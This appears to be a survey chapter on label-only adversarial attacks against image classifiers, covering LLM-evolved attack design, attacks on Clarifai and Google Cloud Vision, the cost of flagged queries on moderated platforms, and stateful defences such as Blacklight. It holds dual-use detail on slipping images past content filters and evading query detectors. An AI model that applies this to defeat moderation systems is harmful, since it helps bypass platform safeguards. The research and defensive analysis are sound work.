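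### Weak points of the L-AutoDA evaluation

Eight images are few for choosing among 200 functions. On the test script, the winner's mean distance was 36% smaller than the Boundary Attack's (0.252 against 0.394). On the 1,000 images, with 10,000 queries, its lead was 23%. Some of that drop probably comes from selection, since the best score on eight images is partly luck. The budget of 8,000 queries also affected the result. Guo and colleagues note that the attack makes slower progress at first but reaches a better result after about 8,000 queries.

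HopSkipJump's result is suspicious because it ended at twice the Boundary Attack's distance, whereas its inventors found it ahead at every query budget on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues may have run it with unsuitable settings, so their function's large lead over it means little. They didn't test the function against Sign-OPT, the evolutionary attack or AutoDA's two programs. The missing AutoDA comparison matters most, because AutoDA's programs fill in the same part of the same template, and comparing them would have shown whether the language model found anything that random search had missed.

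Guo and colleagues write that the function emerged without any human intervention. But people supplied the template, the step-size rule and the list of operations, and GPT-3.5's training data very likely included material about the Boundary Attack. The prompt also confusingly gives the range of s as 0.5 to 1.5, which is the range of a factor in the step-size rule. With s at 0.5, the evolved function would turn any image into static.

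The group also lists a small population, fixed prompts, and a search confined to generate() as limits. GPT-3.5 was far weaker at programming than current models, so the experiment is a poor guide to what a language model could find now.

### Automated design since 2024

Nobody seems to have published a direct successor to L-AutoDA that searches for better label-only walks. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) lists L-AutoDA among many systems that use language models to write algorithms for problems such as scheduling work on servers. *Blind Spot Navigation* (2025) cites L-AutoDA as an inspiration but evolves the concepts in a picture that make vision-language models fail.

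*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can write attacks that break published defences against adversarial examples, work that Athalye and colleagues did by hand on the ICLR defences. It scores each attempt by the attack's success rate, and it isn't limited to attackers who see only labels.

Researchers still design label-only attacks through their own analysis, as Xu and colleagues did with their recent ray searches, but some now automate the choice of settings. Duwe and colleagues designed their population-based attack, DACES, by hand, then tuned it with automated algorithm configuration, which tries many combinations of settings and keeps the best.

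They scored each attack by multiplying the distance at each point of a run by the number of queries so far and adding up the products, so lower is better. Averaged over seven ImageNet networks, DACES scored about 146,000, HopSkipJump 186,000 and the evolutionary attack 255,000. On CIFAR-100, however, DACES averaged about 40,800 over four networks, worse than HopSkipJump at 36,100 and CGBA, a 2023 attack that searches along a semicircle, at 32,000. The CIFAR-100 results don't fit their claim that DACES has the best average performance on both data sets.

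The ImageNet lead is also partly a lead of tuned attacks over untuned ones, because Duwe and colleagues ran the rival attacks with their original parameters. Running the same configuration program on every attack would show how much of the lead comes from the design of DACES.

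## Attacking commercial prediction services

Like most researchers who compare these attacks, Duwe and colleagues used networks on their own computers, where queries are free and the researcher knows every label. Someone attacking a commercial service pays for each image, must stay within a rate limit, and may not know which labels the service can return. Apart from the test on Tencent's face service, three of the groups that developed random-walk attacks tried their attacks under these conditions, on services from Clarifai and Google.

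### Clarifai's brand and celebrity models

Clarifai sells image recognition over the internet. In 2017, Brendel and colleagues attacked two of its models, one that recognises more than 500 brands and another that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. They chose photographs with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped and shrank them to 100 × 100 pixels, and checked that the model identified each one correctly. The models can find several brands or people in a picture, but the attack received only the name with the highest confidence, such as "Pepsi" or "Verizon". The attack succeeded if the model returned any other name, or "None", which means it recognised nothing.

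A 100 × 100 color image has 30,000 values, a fifth as many as a 224 × 224 photograph, so the walk should need about a fifth as many queries. Counting "None" as a success also makes a starting image easy to find, because random static contains no logo.

The paper shows five pictures for each model. Most of the adversarial examples had an MSE between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², a typical change of 8 to 25 brightness levels out of 255. A few, including pictures with the Shell and SAP logos, reached about 10⁻⁷, the same order of magnitude as on ImageNet networks. If the service received ordinary image files, that is equivalent to changing about 195 of a picture's 30,000 pixel values by one level each. Those pictures were probably almost on a decision boundary before the attack.

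Brendel and colleagues concluded that Clarifai's models were harder to attack than networks such as VGG-19, but the larger perturbations could also come from shorter runs. The text gives no query counts for Clarifai. On a ResNet-50, the median MSE of an untargeted walk was still about 7 × 10⁻³ after 5,000 queries, well inside the range they report for Clarifai. They describe most of the altered pictures as nearly indistinguishable from the originals, which is plausible for a change of 8 levels, but a change of 25 levels looks like heavy grain.

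### Google Cloud Vision

Google Cloud Vision returns a list of concepts with confidence scores for each picture. Guo and colleagues attacked it with their low-frequency walk. To succeed, the attack had to make the top concept one that was not on the original list and keep the MSE at or below 0.001 (a typical change of 8 levels).

Guo and colleagues describe a photograph whose top concept was "dog breed". Their walk changed the top concept to "close-up", with a difference they call imperceptible. They found the change reasonably unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. The original walk, which uses ordinary Gaussian noise, had not found a small enough perturbation after 4,000 steps, or 8,000 queries.

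The attack changed the service's answer, but this is a weak kind of misclassification. A close-up of a dog is still a close-up, so the new label may well be correct. The criterion also allows "dog breed" to remain second on the list.

Brunner and colleagues set more demanding goals. They didn't know all of Google's labels, and they noticed that many mean nearly the same thing. An attack that requires the exact label "bear" would reject an image labeled "grizzly bear", although either label would suit the attacker. They therefore wrote criteria that cover groups of labels.

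In the first test, the attack had to make the service label a photograph of a person as a bear. The top label had to contain the word "bear", and the list could not include "face", "facial expression", "skin" or "person". After 346 queries, the service returned only three labels: "Bear" at 65%, "Carnivore" at 55% and "Grizzly Bear" at 53%.

In the second test, the attack had to hide the pedestrians in a street scene. The service originally ranked "Pedestrian" first, at 91%. An image counted as adversarial only if the service's list of labels included neither "Pedestrian" nor related labels such as "person", "walking", "head" and "clothes". After 1,000 queries, the list began with "Vehicle" at 86%, "Car" at 84% and "Fun" at 70%.

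Grouping labels makes an attack easier because the region that satisfies the criterion is the union of the regions for "bear", "grizzly bear" and so on. Its nearest point is therefore at least as close to the original as the nearest point of any one of those regions. The excluded words make the attack harder because they shrink the region.

Such criteria need careful wording. If the program searched the top label for the letters "bear", it would also have accepted "beard", which is a reasonable label for many photographs of men. This would not have affected the published result, since the final label was "Bear".

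Brunner and colleagues write that both perturbations were small enough to fool an unsuspecting person, although the one in the bear picture was still visible. They give no distances for either picture and did not test their claim on people. Their experiments suggest that 346 queries would rarely produce a small perturbation. On Inception-v3, their attack with all three biases brought only 4% of photographs within the distance limit after 500 queries. So either the bear picture was an easy case or they judged it by a looser standard.

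### Small tests that ignored the scores

Clarifai and Google both returned confidence scores, but none of the three groups used them in their attacks. Guo and colleagues point out that Ilyas and colleagues did use the scores in an earlier attack on Google's service. The three groups' attacks, like the Tencent test, therefore model an attacker who goes through an application that hides the scores, not one who queries the service directly.

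The small number of images is a more serious weakness. Brendel and colleagues show ten, Brunner and colleagues show two, and Guo and colleagues describe one. The researchers chose the images themselves and reported no success rates, so the results show that such attacks can work but not how often. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, note that the few label-only attacks tested on commercial systems used three to five images, and attribute this to the cost of the queries.

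### What the queries cost in money and time

Google Cloud charges for each feature, such as label detection or face detection, applied to each image, and the first 1,000 of these units each month are free. A July 2019 copy of its price list shows label detection at $1.50 per 1,000 units up to 5 million a month and $1.00 per 1,000 after that. The rate has probably not changed, since the *Vision AI* page on GetApp, a software directory, still showed a starting price of $1.50 in August 2026.

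The rate limit is less certain because the figure of 1,800 requests a minute for the vision service dates from 2019. In August 2026, Google Cloud listed the same figure for Product Search, a feature that finds products in pictures. The limits apply to a whole project, regardless of how many computers send requests.

The table gives the cost of three attacks on one picture: a short low-frequency walk, the full budget that Brunner and colleagues allowed, and a converged run of the original Boundary Attack. The last column is based on a guess that the service answers each query in half a second.

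| Queries | Price after the free units | Time at 1,800 queries a minute | Time at half a second per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | free | 33 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 15,000 | $21 | 8 minutes | 2 hours |
| 1,200,000 | $1,798.50 | 11 hours | 7 days |

The last column is more realistic for a single walk, which sends one query at a time and would need every answer within 33 milliseconds to reach the rate limit of 1,800 queries a minute. The rate limit matters only to an attacker who works on many pictures at once. Brunner and colleagues also expected the service's response time to be the only limit, and estimated that an attack of about 1,000 queries would take minutes.

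At these prices, a short attack is affordable. Running the attack until it converges costs about as much as a good laptop, but an attacker wouldn't need to, because the final reductions in the perturbation are too small for an ordinary image file to store.

Price only partly explains why the published tests were so small. Repeating Brunner and colleagues' Inception-v3 experiment on Google's service, with 1,000 photographs and 15,000 queries each, would take 15 million queries and cost about $17,500. But running a 1,000-query attack on 100 photographs would cost about $150 and give a usable success rate.

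### Why a flagged query costs more

These prices assume that every query costs the same. That is reasonable for a labelling service, but Debenedetti and colleagues argue that it is wrong for systems that screen out bad material, such as malware or forbidden pictures. Uploading an ordinary photograph to a social network attracts no attention, but a user who uploads a picture that the filter recognises as forbidden may lose the right to post, or the whole account.

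They call a query flagged if the model gives it a bad label, whatever the picture really shows. A harmless picture of a puppy is flagged if the filter makes a mistake, and a successful adversarial example is never flagged, by definition. The attacker's total cost is then

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, c₀ is the basic cost of each one, Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each of those.

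Debenedetti and colleagues measured both numbers by running untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50, treating the original label of each ImageNet photograph as the bad one. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median L2 distance of 10 (a typical change of 6.6 levels) or a median L∞ distance of 8 levels. The last column is calculated by assuming that an account is lost after seven flagged queries, the number of violations after which Meta's published rules in 2023 stopped a user from posting for a day.

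| Attack | Measure | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged | Accounts per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% | 549 |
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% | 711 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% | 218 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 | 54% | 136 |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% | 256 |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 244 | 74% | 35 |

The Boundary Attack has the highest share of flagged queries. In an untargeted attack, the walk rejects a candidate exactly when the model gives it the original label, so every rejection is a flagged query. In the flat-boundary calculation, the walk progresses fastest when about 88% of its candidates fail, close to the measured 84%.

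Counting only total queries therefore makes the Boundary Attack look better than it is. It needs less than half as many total queries as OPT, but only 23% fewer flagged ones. Compared with HopSkipJump, it needs 2.6 times as many total queries and 4 times as many flagged ones.

On a real platform, the limit on flagged queries can restrict an attacker far more than the limit on total queries. X, formerly Twitter, allowed 2,400 posts a day in 2023, so a single account could send all 4,555 queries in two days if none were flagged. If each account were allowed seven flags, the same attack would use up about 549 accounts to alter one picture. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of Facebook and X that an account can make 1,000 to 10,000 times as many ordinary queries as flagged ones.

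The paper calls this estimate an educated guess because platforms reveal little about their filters. A platform may not count every flagged upload as a violation. The estimate also assigns every flagged query the same penalty, which is a simplification because under Meta's rules the first few violations have little consequence and the seventh brings a one-day restriction. Accounts also have a price, since banned users can buy new ones.

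### Attacks that make fewer flagged queries

Debenedetti and colleagues modified four existing attacks to make fewer flagged queries, and report that the new versions make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer. OPT, which had made the most flagged queries, improved the most. Its count fell from 4,975 to 686, which is 28% below the 953 of the original HopSkipJump. The modified HopSkipJump made 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries than the original, depending on the task. The team did not modify the Boundary Attack, which they thought would be hard to improve in this way.

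Under the L2 measure, the modified attacks made fewer flagged queries but needed about 350 to 1,400 times as many queries in total, so they are worthwhile only if avoiding one flagged query justifies making roughly 1,000 ordinary ones. The trade-off is much better under the L∞ measure, where the modified RayS made 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged queries than the original but 2.1 to 3.4 times as many ordinary ones.

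Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that ordinary queries can also use up accounts. They estimate that the modified HopSkipJump makes about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. If an account on X survives ten violations, the 100 flagged queries use up 10 accounts. If the attacker also replaces an account whenever it reaches the daily limit of 2,400 posts, the million ordinary queries use up about 400. An attack designed to protect accounts could therefore need far more of them.

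The framework of Salmani and colleagues lets the attacker set the cost of a flagged query, c*, to any multiple of the cost of an ordinary one, and is designed to keep the total cost low. Earlier label-only attacks in effect set c* to 1, while those of Debenedetti and colleagues set it to infinity. Salmani and colleagues applied the framework to four attacks and tested them on 500 ImageNet photographs. The table gives median L2 distances for three of the attacks from one set of tests. The number in brackets is the total cost allowed per photograph.

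| Attack | c* = 2 (10,000) | c* = 5 (15,000) | c* = 100 (150,000) | c* = 1,000 (250,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 4.09 | 5.19 | 5.21 | 17.49 |
| SurFree, adapted | 3.45 | 3.52 | 3.80 | 7.59 |
| HopSkipJump | 2.24 | 2.77 | 4.66 | 23.72 |
| HopSkipJump, adapted | 2.13 | 2.39 | 2.16 | 12.28 |
| CGBA | 1.21 | 1.42 | 2.22 | 9.97 |
| CGBA, adapted | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1.58 | 6.23 |

When a flagged query counts as two ordinary ones, adapting the attack reduces the distance by 5% for both HopSkipJump and CGBA. When it counts as 1,000, the reductions are 48% for HopSkipJump and 38% for CGBA. Salmani and colleagues describe the improvement as up to 40% in some settings, though their table contains some larger gains. On a ResNet-50, their adapted attacks also beat the modified HopSkipJump of Debenedetti and colleagues when a flagged query counted as 10,000 or more ordinary ones, and when only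 flagged queries counted.

SurFree is the closest of these attacks to the Boundary Attack, because it also picks its directions at random. Its distance fell by 57% in the last column, so an attack that uses random directions can still achieve a large reduction. Neither paper tested an adapted version of the Boundary Attack.

In the last column, the budget allows fewer than 250 flagged queries per photograph. The best distance, 6.23, corresponds to a typical change of 4 levels, which few people would notice. But if an account is lost after seven flags, the attacker could lose up to 35 accounts per photograph.

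### A larger test on a commercial filter

Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of adult content, using 200 images instead of a handful. To avoid collecting new explicit pictures, they used ImageNet photographs that another classifier had labelled as unsafe. The detector rates each image from 1 to 5, and they counted images rated 4 or 5 as flagged. They chose RayS because it was the only attack in their tests that reliably found small perturbations with fewer than 500 queries.

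The original RayS needed 225 queries to reach a median L∞ distance of 32 levels, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The modified version needed 311 queries, of which the detector flagged 79. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that, on a platform with rules like Meta's, an attacker would need 25 accounts per picture with the original attack and 12 with the modified one.

The detector was much harder to fool than a research network. On the ResNet-50, RayS had reached 8 levels with 328 queries, whereas the changes here were four times as large and clearly noticeable, although the pictures were still explicit. Debenedetti and colleagues think rounding is the likely cause. Many label-only attacks measure distances far more finely than one brightness level, but a service that accepts only ordinary image files can't respond to such small differences. RayS keeps a new direction only if it shortens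 the distance, so with whole levels it can't detect an improvement smaller than one level. The same limit applies to a random walk near the end of its run, when each step changes most pixel values by a small fraction of a level.

The company that sells the explicit-image detector expects customers to send explicit pictures, so it charges the same for every query and doesn't penalize anyone for a flagged one. Clarifai's and Google's labelling services also have no reason to object to a picture of a dog. The argument that attackers lose accounts over flagged queries therefore applies to platforms that run a private filter, and is weaker for platforms that use a filter anyone can pay to query.

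### Do real attackers work this way?

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, so the results show what is possible but not how often anyone does it for gain. Debenedetti and colleagues found that earlier attacks on real security systems, including malware detectors, copyright filters and online content blockers, used either full access to the model or transfer attacks. The label-only attacks on real systems had gone through open query interfaces, whose operators did not appear to check queries for inappropriate content. A live platform that bans users is harder to attack than any of the services tested.

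A label-only attack may not be worthwhile for every attacker. Someone who fears a ban would probably try a transfer attack first, even though it fails more often, because preparing the picture sends the platform no flagged queries. Training a substitute model on the platform's own answers would still risk a ban, because the attacker needs labels for forbidden pictures as well as permitted ones. Someone who only wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter also has little reason to make the change invisible, since the picture only has to stay recognisable to its audience.

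Label-only attacks are a more natural choice when the attacker holds the device containing the model. Debenedetti and colleagues give the examples of a phone's authentication system and a self-driving car, where the hardware may prevent anyone from reading out the model. The owner of such a device has no account to lose and pays nothing per query. But a phone usually locks after several failed attempts, which would stop a random walk long before it made useful progress. Online services can take the less drastic step of storing queries and looking for the pattern an attack leaves in them.

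## Defences that watch or disturb the queries

A service that stores its queries can look for an attack in progress, even if no single picture looks suspicious. It can also give some wrong answers, so that the attacker learns less. A random walk is vulnerable to both defences because its queries barely differ from one another and it uses every answer to choose its next step.

### Why the walk gives itself away

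Every candidate is a slightly changed copy of the current image. On a flat boundary, the walk progresses fastest when about 12% of its candidates are accepted, so it sends about eight copies of one image before moving to another that is almost the same. For a 224-pixel photograph, the best sideways step in that calculation is about 0.3% of the distance to the original. At an L2 distance of 10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, such a step typically changes a pixel value by 0.02 of a level on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. If saved as ordinary image files, consecutive candidates would be nearly identical.

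Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive queries from three attacks on ImageNet, including the Boundary Attack, were 20 to 380 times closer together than pairs of randomly chosen photographs.

Longer steps would make the queries less similar, but they nearly always cross the boundary. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) enlarged the Boundary Attack's steps until their detector no longer caught the queries, and the attack no longer converged.

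### A stored vector for every query

The detector of Chen and colleagues keeps a separate history for each user account:

1. A small neural network, the similarity encoder, turns each query into a vector of 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 stored vectors closest to the new one and averages their L2 distances from it.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The service closes the account and clears its history.

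The encoder is there because pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity. Shifting a picture slightly leaves its content the same but changes many pixel values. Training therefore uses pairs of similar pictures, such as an image and a rotated copy, and pairs of different ones. If e₁ and e₂ are the vectors of a similar pair, and e₃ and e₄ those of a different pair, the training minimises

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²).

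The first term pulls similar pictures together, and the second pushes different ones apart until they are a distance m from each other.

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with targeted attacks, which counted as successful if no pixel value differed from the original by more than 0.05 (13 levels). They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would raise an alarm if a user sent them all in random order. The Boundary Attack succeeded on every image, after an average of 14,720 queries and 288 alarms.

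That is one alarm for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible, since the detector needs 50 stored queries before it can judge the next. An attacker who keeps opening accounts can still succeed, but needs 288 of them to make one adversarial example. The protection this gives depends on what an account costs. Chen and colleagues assume that opening one requires something like a valid credit card or phone number.

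An attacker with a single account could avoid each alarm by waiting for the service to delete old queries. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, 288 waits take more than three years. Storing 100 hours of queries from a user who sends 1,800 a minute takes 5.5 GB, which Chen and colleagues priced at $0.14 a month.

The need for 50 stored queries matters more now than in 2019, because the recent attack of Liu and colleagues often succeeds within 50 queries, too few to trigger an alarm. Comparing each query with fewer neighbours would catch shorter attacks, but it would require a stricter threshold to keep false alarms at 0.1%.

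Transfer attacks leave no sequence of queries to detect, so Chen and colleagues suggest combining the detector with adversarial training on examples from several other models. In their test, this cut the success rate of one transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but it raised the classifier's error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### Blacklight's fingerprints

Blacklight compares each query with those of all users, so changing accounts doesn't help the attacker. This requires a fast search. Li and colleagues found that comparing one photograph with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes on a server. Their system compares short fingerprints instead:

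1. It rounds every pixel value to steps of 50 levels, which removes most small changes.
2. It writes the image as one long list of numbers and takes every run of 20 neighbouring numbers (50 for MNIST and ImageNet). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
3. It computes a hash of each run, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. A secret value mixed into the computation prevents outsiders from predicting it.
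4. It keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order. These are the image's fingerprint.
5. If the fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one, the service refuses to answer the query.

If one value in a CIFAR-10 image rounds to a different step, at most 20 of the image's 3,053 hashes change. This replaces about a third of a hash in the fingerprint on average, so near-copies still match.

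Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks on four data sets, using 100 images from each (50 from ImageNet) and at most 100,000 queries per image. Blacklight detected every attack. The table gives the Boundary Attack's results.

| Data set | Queries before detection | Share of queries detected | Median queries without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19 | 61.6% | over 100,000 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 22 | 64.0% | over 100,000 |
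| CIFAR-10 | 28 | 68.8% | 2,076 |
| ImageNet | 48 | 94.9% | 69,509 |

Blacklight detected HopSkipJump after six or seven queries but took longer to detect the Boundary Attack. Li and colleagues attribute the delay to the attack's slow convergence. Its long early steps probably also contribute, because they make the first candidates less alike.

When Blacklight refused the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This is strong evidence that refusal works on CIFAR-10 and reasonable evidence on ImageNet. The evidence is weaker on MNIST and GTSRB, where more than half of the Boundary Attack's runs failed without any defence. Refusal works even though Blacklight misses up to 38% of the queries, probably because the walk doesn't move when a query is refused, so its next candidates resemble the stored queries just as closely.

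On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' detector as a filter that only refuses queries. It detected 1.0% of the Boundary Attack's queries, and 82% of the attacks succeeded. The detector clears its history after each alarm, so it can't detect more than about 2% of queries. Chen and colleagues designed it to close accounts, and the test shows that it needs to do so to be effective.

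Blacklight's false alarm rate was below 0.1% on the test images. Each fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes (50 hashes of 32 bytes), so a million queries need about 2 GB. Searching 100,000 stored fingerprints takes a few milliseconds, and the time hardly grows as more are stored. Li and colleagues suggest emptying the store every day or so. An attacker who paused after each refusal until the next reset would need 2,285 resets on average to finish a Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10, which would take about six years at one reset a day.

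### False alarms and innocent look-alikes

With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per query, a user who sends 1,000 pictures has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. The user would lose one answer per false alarm under Blacklight, but the whole account under a defence that closes accounts. Chen and colleagues concede that a practical system may need a lower rate.

A stricter threshold lowers the false alarm rate but misses more attacks. In the *Blacklight* tests, when Li and colleagues let the Boundary Attack make changes four times as large as the usual limit, the system detected only 40% of the attacks. Lowering the number of hashes that must match from 25 to 15 raised detection to 95%, but the false alarm rate rose to 0.74%.

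Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tried to derive this trade-off mathematically. Their simplest model has a detector that rounds each of an image's d numbers to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm when two queries round to the same values. The attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to every number. If P is the probability that the noise moves at least one number to a different whole number, then

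detection rate ≤ 1 − P · (1 − false alarm rate).

A detector that tolerates more false alarms can therefore detect more attacks, and noisier queries are harder to detect. The published formula for P mistakenly gives the probability that all d numbers move, although one is enough, so the published limit is correct but far too high. The right value is P = 1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a CIFAR-10 image and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the limit on detection is 99.8% at β = 0.1 but only 7% at β = 0.15. Allowing 10% false alarms raises the 7% to only 16%. Real detectors are less brittle because they also accept partial matches.

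Hooda and colleagues also prove a limit on how well a broad class of detectors can detect attacks, but it is too loose to matter in practice. It restricts detection only once the attacker's noise is about as large as the distance between two unrelated pictures.

More usefully, they tested Blacklight and PIHA, a detector that compares perceptual hashes, on samples of a million ordinary images. For both detectors, every increase in the detection rate came with more false alarms, and larger noise made the trade-off worse. Larger noise helps the attacker hide from the detector, but it also made the attacker's estimate of the gradient less accurate.

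Tests on random samples from an image collection understate how often these defences flag honest users, because such samples contain few near-copies. A security camera sends a picture of the same corridor every few seconds, so an honest customer who uses a service to label these pictures looks much like an attacker. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of 50 successive camera stills. With its published settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 in the ImageNet test.

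### Using the scores and the order of the queries

Lee and colleagues distinguish attack queries from ordinary camera pictures by looking at the model's scores, also called soft labels. An attack chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the score of the original label tends to drift as the attack proceeds. They expect the scores of ordinary camera pictures to vary without a trend. The operator can use this difference even if the service returns only labels, because the model still computes the scores.

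Their detector first collects groups of at least 15 similar queries, using a looser test than Blacklight's. It then lists the score of the first query's label across the group, in order of arrival, and applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for correlation over time:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ_k ρ_k² / (n − k).

Here n is the number of queries, and ρ_k is the correlation between the list and a copy of itself shifted by k places. If the scores are independent, Q is usually small. The detector raises an alarm when independent scores would produce a Q at least as large as the measured one less than 2.5% of the time.

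The main test mixed the first 50 queries from each of 20 attacks into a stream of 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. The table gives the results for the Boundary Attack.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack queries detected | False alarms | ImageNet, attack queries detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, published settings | 100% | 28% | 83% | 49% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 73% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
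| Detector of Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 98% | 9% |

Blacklight's 28% false alarm rate is close to the share of camera stills among the innocent queries (2,000 of 7,000), and Lee and colleagues confirm that the stills caused most of the false alarms. After tuning, Blacklight no longer raised false alarms but missed many attack queries, as expected from the trade-off. The new detector does much better on both counts. The paper's summary gives a false alarm rate of at most 6%, but that is an average over five attacks. The rate for the Boundary Attack on ImageNet was 9%, which is still too high for a service that closes flagged accounts.

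In this test, Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera stills, which removes any trend over time and makes the score check look easier than it is. The sequences of successive stills are a fairer test, and the new detector flagged none of them. However, real cameras record gradual changes, such as nightfall or a lorry parking in view, which could make the scores drift without an attack. The published tests are too small to show how often that would happen.

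The detector needs little memory or computing time, using about 25 MB on ImageNet and processing roughly 30,000 queries in 2.5 minutes on an ordinary processor.

Lee and colleagues report that adaptive attackers have defeated Blacklight and similar detectors, so the detection rates for unmodified attacks are best cases. Their own detector withstood an existing adaptive attack, but they tried only one, on 20 images from each data set, which is too little testing to show that it would withstand others.

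### Why one wrong answer misleads the walk

A service can also disturb the attack by occasionally returning a random wrong label. Because the Boundary Attack never rechecks a favourable answer, one such label can move the walk across the boundary, to an image that the model normally classifies correctly.

Random wrong labels often make the walk accept a candidate by mistake. Suppose that 5% of answers are random wrong labels and 12% of candidates are truly adversarial. An untargeted attack counts any wrong label as a success, so the walk mistakenly accepts 5% of the other 88%, or 4.4% of all candidates. That is about one false success every 23 queries, and more than a quarter of all accepted steps.

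These errors compound. Once the walk is on the wrong side of the boundary, most neighbouring images have the original label, so it advances mainly through further wrong answers, each of which takes it closer to the original. A sideways step can still cross back while the boundary is near, but this becomes less likely with each wrong answer that lets the walk advance. The attack also shortens its steps after many failures, which makes it even harder to return.

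In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) measured the damage on 500 MNIST digits. For each attack, they took the line from the original digit to the attack's final image and measured how far along it the label truly changes. The table gives the median distance. In the repeated versions, the attack sends every query three times and takes the majority answer.

| Attack | No random labels | 5% random labels | 10% random labels | Median queries at 5% |
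|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.46 | 15.58 | 15.84 | 27,561 |
| Boundary Attack, repeated | 0.49 | 15.60 | 15.90 | 82,716 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.61 | 2.16 | 3.67 | 13,333 |
| HopSkipJump, repeated | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.32 | 42,009 |
| PopSkipJump | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 17,856 |

Two tables in the paper give the same results in units that differ by a factor of 100, so the scale of these distances is unclear, but the ratios are reliable. With 5% random labels, the Boundary Attack's distance grows 34-fold. Doubling that share to 10% barely changes the distance, so the walk probably had almost no information about the right direction even at 5%.

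Repeating each query three times and taking the majority label isn't enough for the Boundary Attack to succeed. The majority is still wrong about 0.7% of the time, or about 200 times in a run of 27,500 steps. HopSkipJump recovers much better with repeated queries, because it estimates its direction from an average that a few errors barely change.

The test covers untargeted attacks on a data set with ten labels. Random labels would probably hinder a targeted attack on ImageNet much less, because a random wrong label would match the target only once in 999 times. A false success would then occur about once in 23,000 queries, so a short run might have none.

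### Attacks built for noise, and the cost to users

PopSkipJump is a version of HopSkipJump that estimates how noisy the answers are and sends as many queries as it needs to compensate. With 5% random labels, it needed 25% more queries than without them and ended only 5% farther from the original. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tried it on published defences that randomise the model or its input, and concluded that these add almost no robustness against label-only attacks. Strong noise increases the number of queries the attack needs, sometimes by orders of magnitude. This could help a service that also stores queries, since each extra query is another chance to detect the attack.

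Random labels also affect honest users. At a 5% rate, a classifier with 92% accuracy falls to about 87%, and a customer who sends 20 pictures has a 64% chance of getting at least one random label. Customers could ask several times and take the majority answer, but so could an attacker. By comparison, Blacklight refused fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary test images, but a far larger share of camera stills.

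A service could limit the damage by misleading only the users whose queries raise an alarm. Li and colleagues considered this for Blacklight but chose to refuse the queries instead. Convincing false answers take more computation and record-keeping, and the service must avoid giving the attacker a correct answer by accident. A refusal is also better for an innocent user, who at least knows that something went wrong.
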